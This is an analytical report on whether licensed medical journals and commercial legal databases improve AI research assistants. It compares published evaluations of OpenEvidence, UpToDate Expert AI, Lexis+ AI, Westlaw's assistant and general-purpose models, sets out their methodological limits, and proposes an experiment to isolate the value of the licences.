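European carmakers have a duty to share their documents. Medical publishers have no comparable duty, so developers of clinical assistants get access to closed journals by contract. Several have bought access to leading journals, assuming that better sources lead to better answers. Two studies in June 2026 compared such assistants with general-purpose models. Doctors rated the general models higher in one study and preferred the clinical assistant in the other. Neither result shows how much the journals contributed, because the systems also differed in many other ways.

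### Which medical sources are open

Most medical research is partly open. PubMed has more than 39 million records with titles, abstracts and keywords, according to *Is it worth publishing Open Access?*, a study of papers on medical education. PubMed links to full texts on publishers' sites and in PubMed Central rather than hosting them. An assistant without a licence can therefore usually find a trial's main result in its abstract, but it may not learn which patients the trial excluded, how doctors reduced the dose when side effects appeared, or what happened in a small subgroup.

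| Source | Open or closed to an assistant | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | Mostly open | PubMed records |
| Open-access papers | Open to readers, partly open to software | PubMed Central |
| Government guidance | Open | Material from the US drug regulator (FDA) and disease control agency (CDC) |
| Professional societies' guidelines | Varies by society | The American Academy of Neurology (AAN) publishes its guidelines on its website, while NCCN bans AI input |
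| Full text of subscription journals | Mostly closed | *New England Journal of Medicine* |
| Commercial reference works | Closed | UpToDate |

Guidelines are the hardest to classify because each medical society sets its own terms. A society can also make exceptions, as NCCN did for OpenEvidence in 2025. A general-purpose model with web search may therefore lack permission to use a guideline that a clinical assistant can quote.

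### What publishers sell to assistants

OpenEvidence is an American assistant for doctors that searches medical literature and cites what it finds. Its founder, Daniel Nadler, says the company has trained it only on sources that copyright law allows it to use, according to *OpenEvidence*, a review of the product. The company started with freely available government sources, such as the FDA and the CDC, and later added licensed journals.

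OpenEvidence's first big journal agreement was with the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). The company announced in February 2025 that it would receive everything that five NEJM titles had published since 1990, including multimedia (OpenEvidence, 2025). A similar agreement with the JAMA Network covers the full text of 13 journals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *JAMA signs multi-year deal with OpenEvidence to inform AI-powered medical search engine*. One of the 13, *JAMA Network Open*, is open access anyway. Knowledgespeak reports that Wiley's licence adds more than 400 journals and the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a collection of evidence summaries that guideline writers often use.

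The NEJM and JAMA announcements both describe the content as informing the answers doctors receive. That wording fits a retrieval licence but leaves unclear whether OpenEvidence may also train models on the journals. *Springer Nature and OpenEvidence announce agreement to maximise exposure of trusted findings* (2026) is clearer about retrieval, stating that doctors can retrieve and cite Springer Nature's content in OpenEvidence from 5 August 2026, with attribution and links to the original research.

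UpToDate Expert AI, the assistant for Wolters Kluwer's reference work UpToDate, answers from articles by UpToDate's own experts. There are about 7,600 of them, according to company text published by the Chinese news site 鲁网 (2026). They select, appraise and grade studies before anything enters the collection, so the assistant doesn't have to search the journals when a doctor asks a question.

*Tracing the path of 37,050 studies into practice across 18 specialties* followed 2.4 million papers from 2011 to 2020 and found that UpToDate had cited only about 1.5% of them. The share ranged from 0.4% in pathology to 2.4% in neurology, and practice guidelines were the type of article most likely to be cited. A small, edited corpus should make the right passage easier to find (higher r in the accounting formula), but it is more likely to have nothing on an unusual question (lower c).

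Licensed journals are starting to set products apart less. In April 2026, Abridge (2026), whose software works from doctors' conversations with patients, announced its own agreements with NEJM and JAMA. In October, six publishers, including Sage and the BMJ Group, agreed to share more than 20 million papers with Redpine, a Swedish company that gives AI firms access to non-public data. Times Higher Education's *Publishers to share 20 million research papers with AI start-up* (2026) reports that Redpine will pay publishers and authors each time a paper is used. Through Redpine, a developer of a general-purpose assistant could get access to closed papers without negotiating with each publisher.

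### The study that put general models ahead

A team at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, published the first of the opposing studies in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026. An early version, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the published version, the team reran the comparison with newer models and added a test using real questions from clinicians.

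According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' criticisms and the team's replies, the researchers queried GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 for the final version. They used the models' APIs (connections for other software), with search tools switched on. They typed questions into OpenEvidence and UpToDate by hand, some as early as autumn 2025, because neither offered a public API.

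There were three tests:

- 500 multiple-choice exam questions from MedQA
- 500 single-turn prompts from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations from OpenAI, graded against criteria that doctors had written
- 100 anonymised questions that clinicians had put to NYU Langone's in-house version of GPT during routine care

The general models outperformed both clinical tools on all three. For the real questions, 12 American doctors scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three doctors rated each answer. The team also included Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results.

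| System | Mean score (1–4) | Questions it declined |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3% |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% |

All the statistically significant differences were between the top three systems and the bottom three. All 12 doctors ranked the general models above the clinical tools. But the systems did not differ significantly in how often they gave harmful or invented content, so the ranking mostly reflects how good the acceptable answers were.

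OpenEvidence's lowest score was for clarity, at 2.84. If the overall score is a simple average of the four criteria, it averaged about 3.37 on the other three. Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. Licensing more journals would do little to make its answers clearer.

UpToDate's result depends heavily on how the doctors marked refusals. If they gave every refusal the lowest score of 1, the answers UpToDate did give would have averaged about 3.68, roughly level with Gemini's. The true figure is lower if the doctors gave refusals some credit for safety, as they may well have. A cautious designer would want a tool to decline when its corpus has no answer, but an average that includes refusals penalises the tool for doing so.

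### Objections to the first study

The reviewers' main concern was circularity. OpenAI had made HealthBench, and in the first draft one OpenAI model did all the grading while another scored highest. The team replaced the single grader with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which were also being tested. One reviewer called this an improvement but said the doctors' ratings should be the main evidence and HealthBench supplementary.

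MedQA and HealthBench are also public, so the general models may have been trained on their questions. But the general models also outperformed both clinical tools on the 100 hospital questions, which had never been public, so prior exposure is unlikely to explain the whole result.

The study's questions have a bias of their own, because clinicians had originally put them to a general-purpose chatbot. Doctors may use a chatbot to think through a case and a clinical reference tool to look up a fact. Adam Rodman, a doctor and AI researcher who was not involved in the study, said in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) that he uses OpenEvidence to check a drug dose but asks a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

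Individual ratings were also noisy. The team measured agreement on single answers at only 0.10 to 0.20, on a scale where 0 is what chance would give and 1 is perfect. But most disagreements were between neighbouring scores, and averages over 100 questions are steadier than single ratings. Another possible bias, raised by MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi, is that doctors may score general models higher because their writing is more fluent.

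OpenEvidence went further and demanded a retraction and a public apology. It accused the team of "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest". The company said the researchers had asked for an API to power a competing medical AI at their hospital, and that the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they stood by the study and had disclosed relevant interests as their institution and the journal required.

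The team submitted the paper and posted the first version on 1 December 2025, more than six months before publication. These dates don't settle the dispute without the date of the API request. A commercial interest could have influenced the choice of questions and systems to test, but it is less likely to have influenced the 12 doctors, who did not know whose answers they were rating.

UpToDate complained more narrowly that the sample was small and that nobody else could reproduce it. The team published its scoring guide and some sample questions but not all 100, so outsiders can't check how many depended on a closed guideline or paper.

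One reviewer also pointed to NOHARM, an earlier test of clinical safety in which a specialised model narrowly beat the best general one. General models had thus already lost at least one comparison before the second June study.

### The study that put OpenEvidence ahead

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, tested OpenEvidence against GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. They started with questions that American doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence between 7 and 14 June 2026. A model lightly rewrote each question to remove anything that could identify a person, without changing its clinical content. All the general models had web search on, as in the first study.

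The graders were 149 practising doctors in 36 states. In each comparison, a doctor saw a question from their own specialty with two answers side by side, identically formatted and without the systems' names. For each of five qualities, the doctor rated one answer much better or somewhat better than the other, or the two about equal. The final set had 620 questions and 1,156 comparisons. Two thirds of the doctors were assigned to see only the text of the answers, and the rest also saw the citations.

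The main measure was the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

The win difference ranges from −100%, if graders always preferred the other system, to 100%, if they always preferred the system being scored. Ties count as comparisons but not as wins or losses. For example, when doctors compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5 for accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence 45.0% of the time and GPT-5.5 14.7% of the time, and rated the rest about equal, so the win difference was 30.3 points. The table gives each system's average win difference against the other three, for doctors who saw only the text.

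| Quality | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | 29.6 | 3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | 38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Ease of verifying | 26.2 | 0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | 3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

The 24.7-point win difference for accuracy reflects which answers doctors preferred. Nobody marked the answers as right or wrong, so it does not mean that OpenEvidence gave 24.7% more correct answers. A doctor could prefer one of two correct answers because it was more precise. When Feng and colleagues counted only "much better" as a win and "much worse" as a loss, OpenEvidence's lead fell to 9.6 points, so most of it had come from modest preferences.

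Doctors also spent a median of about two minutes on each comparison, which is enough time to spot an error in a familiar subject but not to read the papers behind two long answers. The accuracy ratings therefore reflect specialists' own knowledge, which may miss a detail that has changed recently or appears only in the full text of a trial.

### How much OpenEvidence's involvement matters

OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the doctors who answered. None of the study's authors works for the company, and an independent statistician followed a plan fixed in advance and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. The team has also published the questions, answers and ratings, so critics can check them more easily than the hospital questions.

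The company emailed 12,000 doctors, of whom 214 responded and 149 (1.2%) finished. Such a small group may differ from other doctors in its interest in AI or its opinion of OpenEvidence. Blinding reduces the effect of that opinion but may not remove it, because regular users could recognise OpenEvidence's style. The graders with OpenEvidence accounts, about half of the total, gave it an accuracy win difference of 33.8 points, compared with 22.6 among those without accounts. Familiarity is a less likely explanation for the lead among doctors without accounts.

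A more serious problem is that the questions came from doctors who had chosen to ask OpenEvidence, presumably because they expected a good answer. The company has also had a strong incentive to tune its product to these questions. As a check, Feng and colleagues repeated the test on 187 HealthBench questions. OpenEvidence still led on accuracy, but by a smaller margin of 14.1 points, which suggests that the source of the questions explains only part of its lead.

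Doctors also tended to rate longer answers as more accurate and complete, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. When GPT-5.5 wrote the longer answer, its accuracy win difference was close to zero. OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 17.2 points even when its answer was shorter, so length can't account for its lead.

The ratings for source quality seem most relevant to licensed journals, but the doctors in the main analysis couldn't see the citations. They could judge sources only by what the text mentioned, such as the name of a guideline. Among doctors who could see the citations, OpenEvidence's lead grew to 59.3 points on source quality and 35.7 points on accuracy. A famous journal in the reference list may have made the same text look more accurate. Citations may also have revealed which system wrote the answer, which is why the researchers made the text-only comparison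 their main one.

The three general models also graded the pairs of answers. They mostly agreed with the doctors on which system was best, although GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy. Their rankings of the other systems differed substantially from the doctors'. This is a reason to trust the *Nature Medicine* team's human ratings more than its automated HealthBench scores.

### Why neither study isolates the journals

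Feng and colleagues suggest that the results may conflict because the studies differed in the source of the questions, the number and specialties of the graders, and whether answers were scored separately or compared in pairs. The second study also used newer versions of GPT and Claude, but both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did better than OpenEvidence on the hospital questions and worse on OpenEvidence's own. Because the Gemini version was the same, that reversal must be due to the questions, the grading, a change in OpenEvidence or some combination of them.

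OpenEvidence had licences for NEJM and JAMA throughout the period, so licensed content can't explain why it won in some studies and lost in others.

Licensed journal content might still have helped OpenEvidence in both studies. OpenEvidence differs from a general model in at least five ways: the underlying model, its instructions, the search software, the corpus and the style of the answers. The general models also had access to abstracts, free papers and public guidelines on the open web. Even a perfectly run comparison would show which product doctors prefer, but not whether OpenEvidence would be worse without its licences. The *Nature Medicine* team said that it couldn't tell why the clinical tools did worse, because their designs are secret, and Feng and colleagues credit OpenEvidence's advantage to engineering and customisation in general.

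OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models than the ones tested. In July 2026, OpenEvidence added EvidenceGrade, which shows doctors the strength of the evidence cited in each answer (OpenEvidence, 2026), and the Springer Nature agreement took effect the next month. OpenEvidence doesn't publish version numbers, so Feng and colleagues could identify the version they tested only by its date, 15 June.

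### Restricting a search to guideline sites

Masanneck and colleagues (2025) held more things constant in an earlier experiment, *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, which tested domain-restricted retrieval (searching only chosen professional sources). They put 130 questions based on American Academy of Neurology (AAN) guidelines to three versions of Perplexity, a general assistant that searches the web. Half the questions were factual and half described a patient. Each version answered every question four times using the open web and four times using only the AAN's website and its journals' site. Neurologists who didn't know the set-up marked each answer correct, inaccurate or wrong.

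| Perplexity version | Correct with the open web | Correct with the two neurology sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% |

Restricting the search raised accuracy by 8 to 18 points without changing the model or adding documents. The weakest version gained the most. Sonar and Sonar-Pro used the same underlying model, but Sonar-Pro could read more sources at once. With the restricted search, basic Sonar did almost as well as Sonar-Pro did when searching the open web.

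The restriction worked by raising r, the chance of finding the right guideline, and by keeping weaker pages out of the prompt. It did not raise c in the formula, because the open web already included both sites. When basic Sonar cited at least one non-professional source, such as a news site or blog, its odds of a higher rating were half as high. The strongest version showed no such significant effect, perhaps because it was better at ignoring poor sources.

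The gain is probably larger than most doctors would see, because the researchers wrote the questions from AAN guidelines and then directed the assistant to the AAN's own sites, where the answers were. Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the test with European guidelines instead. They also propose a first step in which software chooses which sites to search for each question. The software's mistakes would reduce the gain, since an assistant limited to the wrong society's website can't find the right guideline.

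OpenEvidence answered 82.5% of the same questions correctly, about the same as the two stronger Perplexity versions on the open web. The difference between OpenEvidence and the best restricted version was not statistically significant. OpenEvidence gave identical answers when asked again, so its score is based on only 130 distinct answers and has a margin of error of about 6.5 points.

The researchers tested OpenEvidence in March 2025, about three weeks after it announced the NEJM agreement, so its score is weak evidence of how the product performs with all its present licences. Still, the experiment shows that a free guideline and a well-targeted search can match a specialised medical index, at least where a guideline settles the question. In an earlier test on the same questions, GPT-4o with only the relevant guidelines scored one or two points below the two best restricted versions. GPT-4o's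 remaining errors were more likely to come from using the guidelines badly than from failing to find them.

### Whether the citations support the answers

Licensed journals might help doctors check answers even if they don't make the answers more accurate. Checking requires real citations, and OpenEvidence does well on this point. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined all 4,979 citations in its answers to 150 standard prompts. The study confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. Most of the references were recent and came from high-impact journals.

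A real reference can still fail to support the sentence it follows, and Lotan and colleagues didn't test for that. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 studies up to January 2026, also found no fabricated citations, but it did find errors of interpretation even where the citations were accurate. A licence to use a paper can't prevent an assistant from drawing the wrong conclusion from it. OpenEvidence performed best on structured questions that a guideline answers and less consistently on complex cases.

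Few doctors could check every reference, since the answers in the audit had about 33 citations each. EvidenceGrade rates the strength of a cited study, but a strong study can still be about a different group of patients. Lu and colleagues (2026) have built a family of small models that may help, called Med-V1, which check whether an article supports a claim. Running such a model over the answers would fill the gap in the audit. It would need the full text, because the sentence that supports or contradicts a claim may not be in the abstract. Providing that text is a practical benefit of licences that neither June study measured.

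### Abstracts compared with full text

There appears to be no published test comparing the same clinical assistant's answers from abstracts with its answers from full articles. That comparison would come closest to measuring the value of a journal licence, because an unlicensed system already has the abstracts.

Abstracts can be enough for some questions. In biomedical experiments by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, retrieval clearly helped in only one case, when PubMed abstracts were used to answer questions that experts had based on the PubMed literature.

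Feng and colleagues published 20 randomly chosen questions, which give a rough idea of how often doctors need more than abstracts and public guidance. One doctor asked what size distinguishes a pulmonary nodule from a pulmonary mass, which is textbook knowledge. Others asked how to manage pelvic inflammatory disease or whether a pneumococcal vaccine fits current recommendations, and public guidance covers both. Only one doctor clearly asked for a detail of a particular study, the percentage of patients in the OPRA trial who had N2 rectal cancer (cancer that has reached several nearby lymph nodes). Trial reports usually put such figures in a table of patients' characteristics, not in the abstract.

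Twenty questions are too few for a reliable estimate, and some of the other questions may depend on a closed guideline. Still, if about one question in 20 needs closed full text, a licence could make a large difference to the answers to those questions but hardly change an assistant's average score.

### An experiment that would isolate the journals

To measure the value of licensed journals, a researcher would keep the model, instructions, search software and answer format the same and change only the documents. The same questions would go through four conditions:

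1. No documents, which measures model memory.
2. Open sources only: abstracts, open-access papers and free guidelines.
3. The same open sources plus the full text of the licensed journals.
4. The right passages from the licensed articles, placed directly in the prompt.

The difference between the second and third conditions measures the value of the licences. Because the open sources already include the journals' abstracts, it also provides the missing comparison of abstracts with full text. The difference between the third and fourth conditions shows how much poor search worsens the assistant's answers. Specialists should mark each answer against the governing document and say which answer they prefer, without seeing the citations.

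The choice of questions matters as much as the conditions. Suppose that 5% of doctors' questions need closed full text, and that access raises accuracy on those questions from 40% to 80%. Average accuracy over all questions then rises by only 2 points. A study would need about 5,000 questions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 84% to 86%. If every question needed closed full text, about 20 in each condition would give the same chance of detecting the rise from 40% to 80%. The two June studies, with 100 and 620 real questions, would have been too small to detect the 2-point effect even if they had changed only the documents.

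A good experiment needs two sets of questions. Specialists would write the first set about details that appear in recent licensed articles but not in their abstracts, to measure how much access helps when a question depends on it. The second set would be a random sample of real queries. Specialists would sort these by the kind of document needed to answer each one, to estimate how often real questions depend on licensed articles.

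OpenEvidence could run this experiment most easily, by turning off its licensed journals in a test version. Outsiders could run a weaker one. Feng and colleagues published OpenEvidence's answers from June 2026, before the Springer Nature agreement took effect. A researcher could ask the same questions again and check whether answers improved more on questions that a Springer Nature article settles than on questions that another publisher's article settles. Other changes to the product should affect both groups about equally, so a larger improvement in the Springer Nature group would suggest that the new content had helped.

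## What do legal assistants gain from commercial databases?

Legal assistants have an advantage over clinical ones because the documents that settle most legal questions are public. Legislatures and courts publish them, and in the United States nobody can own the copyright in the law. Lawyers still pay for Westlaw, owned by Thomson Reuters, and its main rival, LexisNexis. Both companies add their own material to the public texts and sell assistants that search it. In a 2025 comparison, assistants built on legal databases cited better sources than ChatGPT with web search, but their answers were no more accurate. The comparison included neither Westlaw nor LexisNexis, so it provides little evidence about the material that only they hold.

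### Three layers of legal material

| Layer | Examples | What it adds to an answer | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary law | Opinions, statutes, regulations | The rule itself and the authority to cite for it | Public, but sometimes costly to collect |
| Editorial layer | Headnotes, topic indexes, overruling signals | A route to the right case and a warning about the wrong one | Mostly closed |
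| Secondary sources | Treatises, practice guides | An explanation of how the rules fit together | Mostly closed |

A headnote is an editor's short summary of one point of law in an opinion. Westlaw also has a numbered index of legal topics, which helps with search by separating unrelated rules that have similar wording, but only if an assistant uses it. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested both publishers' assistants. When they asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a different concept. Headnotes belong to the publisher, and Thomson Reuters sued a start-up, Ross Intelligence, for copying them.

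The editorial layer also includes a citator, a record of how later courts have treated each case. Westlaw's citator is KeyCite, and LexisNexis's is Shepard's. A red flag in KeyCite means at least one point of law in the case no longer holds.

With treatises and practice guides, an assistant doesn't have to piece a rule together from several court opinions. Practical Law, a Thomson Reuters collection, has more than 90,000 resources written and curated by over 650 lawyers. These guides don't bind courts, so a lawyer normally has to cite the underlying statute or case as well.

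### A real case that is no longer good law

Suppose a lawyer in California asks whether the police may search a car for identification papers when the driver can't produce any. An assistant searches a collection of opinions and finds *In re Arturo D.*, in which the state's Supreme Court upheld such a search in 2002. The assistant describes the ruling accurately and links to it, so the lawyer can confirm that the case is real and supports the answer. But the same court overruled *Arturo D.* in 2019, in *People v. Lopez*, and the lawyer can't learn that from the text of the 2002 opinion.

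In the accounting formula, this counts as a failed search, because the assistant found *Arturo D.* instead of *Lopez*, the governing document. A citator would have flagged *Arturo D.* and pointed to *Lopez*. Without one, the assistant could look up every later case that cites *Arturo D.*, but would then have to work out which reject it and which only mention it. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes automatic detection of overturned cases as an unresolved research problem. For that reason, its system searches past briefs, public directives and internal documents instead of searching case law directly. Some of these contain alerts about overturned cases.

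The same paper cites an estimate that appeals courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions. If an assistant cited five lower-court decisions at random, the chance that at least one had been reversed would be about one in three. The real risk could be higher or lower, because assistants don't choose at random and a reversal may concern a different point from the one cited.

An assistant that has the citator can still make the mistake. LexisNexis owns Shepard's, yet in an answer to Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI described *Arturo D.* as good law and cited *Lopez* in support. In another answer, it applied the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overturned in 2022. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which no court had overturned and which had a positive Shepard's symbol. The error came from the description of *Casey* in *Reynolds*.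 A Shepard's symbol applies to a whole case, so it can't show that one passage is outdated.

Westlaw's assistant sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the answer first and added citations later, leaving out any case with a red flag. If so, the red flags made matters worse, because they led the software to omit the citations that would have let a lawyer discover the problem.

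### What the free collections cover

CourtListener, run by the non-profit Free Law Project, is probably the largest free collection for AI assistants. Free Law Project's *CourtListener Is Now Available Inside Claude* (2026) describes millions of federal and state decisions going back centuries, along with federal court filings. CourtListener also records which cases cite which, according to Free Law Project's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server for Agentic Access*. Citators are built from this kind of record, but a citation alone doesn't show whether the later court agreed with the earlier one.

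Harvard Law School's Caselaw Access Project scanned the library's printed case reports and put about 6.7 million decisions online. It covers officially published state and federal decisions up to about 2020 and omits most unpublished ones. Harvard's agreement with the company that paid for the scanning restricted bulk use until 2024. An assistant can use the collection for older precedents but needs another source to check whether they are still good law.

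Court filings cost more to collect than opinions. PACER, the federal courts' online records system, has long charged 10 cents a page, capped at $3 for most documents, although opinions are free. At that rate, a developer would pay $1 million for a million ten-page filings. Free Law Project's RECAP archive offers many of these filings for free. State courts have no single equivalent of PACER, even though they handle the vast majority of cases (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). CourtListener has state opinions and plans to add filings from courts in five states.

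Free data is enough to catch the best-known kind of AI error, citations to cases that don't exist. The researcher Damien Charlotin's public database lists more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide that involve AI-fabricated material, including more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers. CourtListener's free lookup service checks a brief's citations against the more than 18 million in its records and flags any it can't find. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a test of software that detects false citations, also checks them against CourtListener, and turns to the open web only when CourtListener's records are inconclusive or lack the case.

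According to Hicks, other errors need different checks. Someone has to read a cited case to see whether it supports the claim. A lawyer needs a commercial citator to check whether the case is still good law, at least until Free Law Project finishes the free citator it is building. More than 80 volunteer legal experts have helped create a test for the free citator. No database can judge whether the argument is good, so a lawyer who knows the client has to do that.

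### The 2024 test of Lexis and Westlaw

*Hallucination-Free?* was the first systematic test of the major publishers' assistants. Its 202 questions consisted of 80 on general legal research, 70 that depended on a particular place or time, 30 on simple facts about cases, and 22 that contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions in advance so they couldn't later select ones that made the products look bad. They entered each question by hand between March and May 2024 and graded the answers themselves. Another grader, who couldn't see the original grades, agreed with 85.4% of a sample of them.

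An answer counted as accurate if it was correct and its sources supported it. It counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

| Assistant | What it searched | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | Cases, statutes, treatises and guides | 65% | 18% | 17% |
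| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Cases, statutes, headnotes, index and KeyCite | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | Practice guides only | 20% | 62% | About 18% |

Practical Law's guides were too narrow to answer many of the questions, which explains most of the incomplete answers. The other two assistants had access, in principle, to every document they needed, so c in the formula was close to 1 for both. Their errors came from how they searched for and used the documents. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers. Faulty reasoning was the most common cause of Westlaw's, contributing to 61% of them. In one answer, Westlaw's assistant said the Supreme Court had held the opposite of what it actually held in *Robers v. United States*.

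Magesh and colleagues also gave the questions to GPT-4 with no documents, and it hallucinated more often than any of the three products. But the answers that Westlaw's assistant and Ask Practical Law AI did give were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Westlaw's assistant appears to have run on GPT-4 too, so this comes close to comparing one model with and without a commercial database. The comparison is imperfect because the products had different instructions and Westlaw's answers were long, averaging 350 words, which gave them more chances to contain a false statement.

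Practical Law's assistant sometimes gave wrong answers when the service's guides contained the correct information. Asked when the *Casey* abortion standard applies, it answered as though *Casey* were still in force. The three articles it cited all discussed the Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Casey*, one of them in its title.

### Real citations and supporting citations

LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". This could be true in a narrow sense, because the links led to real documents. But when the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI offered a real opinion by another judge. Thomson Reuters used the word "hallucination" inconsistently, and one executive seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations. Much of the disagreement between the vendors and the researchers is therefore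 about whether an answer that cites a real document can still count as a hallucination.

After the test, LexisNexis released a new version of its assistant and said it promised "not perfection" but that all linked citations were free of hallucinations. The first release of the study covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, because the company had turned down three requests for access to Westlaw's assistant. It gave the researchers access after that release. A practice-guide tool is arguably a poor choice for questions about case law, but Magesh and colleagues note that Thomson Reuters marketed Practical Law for general legal research.

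The questions were also deliberately difficult, so the error rates don't measure how often the products failed in ordinary work. All three products may have improved in the more than two years since the test. Thomson Reuters (2026) describes an in-house test that checks whether each cited source "actually supports the claim". This is much closer to the researchers' standard, but a vendor's test of its own product is weaker evidence than an outside test.

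### A randomised trial with law students

Schwarcz and colleagues, in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested whether such tools improve their users' work. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), the magazine of Michigan's law school, 127 law students each completed six tasks, such as drafting a contract, writing a memo or analysing a complaint. They did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, a retrieval-based tool from the legal research company vLex. The researchers assigned the tools at random.

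Both tools significantly improved the quality of the students' work. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) reports that work done with Vincent AI contained far fewer hallucinations than work done with o1-preview, and fewer than work done without AI. vLex had an interest in publicising that result, although two universities ran the trial.

The difference in hallucinations could well come from the legal sources that Vincent AI retrieves. But, as in the comparisons of clinical assistants, the two tools also differ in other ways, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the documents. o1-preview also lacked the kind of search tool that general assistants now use.

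### ChatGPT against three legal products

In *VLAIR* (2025), the AI testing company Vals AI compared a general assistant that could search the web with specialised legal assistants. It collected 200 questions on American law with reference answers from law firms. In July 2025, it put the questions to ChatGPT and to legal products from Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Practising lawyers also answered them without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

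Accuracy made up half of the overall score. ChatGPT scored 80% on accuracy, and so did the legal products on average. Authority of sources made up 40% of the overall score. The legal products led ChatGPT by an average of 6 points on authority, which added only 2.4 points to their overall score. All four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, compared with 69% for the lawyers.

To get full marks for authority, an answer had to cite the sources in the reference answer. Weaker but valid sources, such as a lower court's ruling, got partial credit. ChatGPT sometimes gave a correct answer without citing the law behind it. One question asked how many states require hospitals to use a standard form for financial assistance. The reference answer listed three states, one of which had just repealed its law. ChatGPT correctly found the other two but cited only an article on the subject. The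 legal products found fewer states or none.

Currency was the only category in which ChatGPT did better than the legal products on authority. Vals AI suggests this is because ChatGPT searches the live web, while legal products often search only their own databases. A closed database can keep out unreliable pages, but it can also lack recent changes in the law. However, when asked for the 2025–2026 limits on campaign contributions, ChatGPT told the user to check official websites, while all three legal products found the answer.

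Vals AI concludes that proprietary databases make a difference "even if composed mainly of publicly available data". The reference answers to its published sample questions do link to free sites such as Cornell's legal library, Justia and government pages, so ChatGPT could in principle have found the same documents. The legal products' lead on authority therefore probably comes more from better selection and search than from access to closed text.

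The study can't measure what Westlaw or LexisNexis would add. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing from the study. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but didn't want its results made public. Vendors are more likely to withhold poor results than good ones, so the published scores may overstate how well legal products perform as a group.

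The questions also told each product which body of law to search, such as "California primary law". That removed one of the harder parts of legal research and may have helped ChatGPT catch up. On the 14 questions that involved several jurisdictions, scores fell by an average of 14 points, although ChatGPT's score did not fall.

### Tests with free case law in 2026

Newer tests give general models direct access to case law. In Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), models search CourtListener and the web to answer questions written by practising lawyers. The benchmark has 208 test questions, with a three-hour limit for each (*Thomson*, 2026). An answer passes only if it contains every element the lawyers considered essential, about nine on average.

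By August, Claude Opus 5 had the best score, passing 55.3% of the questions. Claude Fable 5 passed 49.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48.1%. Their developers have since released newer models. Opus 5 earned 90.6% of the available points, so most of its failures were answers that left out one or two essential elements. This resembles the results on revised clinical guidelines, where models usually identified the change but often omitted part of it.

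The results most relevant to commercial citators are those on questions about whether a rule is still good law or how it has evolved. Across all models, which had only free sources, the pass rate on these questions was 27.3%, close to the 28.4% on the whole test. The pass rate was lower, at 20.7%, on questions that required reconciling conflicting authorities.

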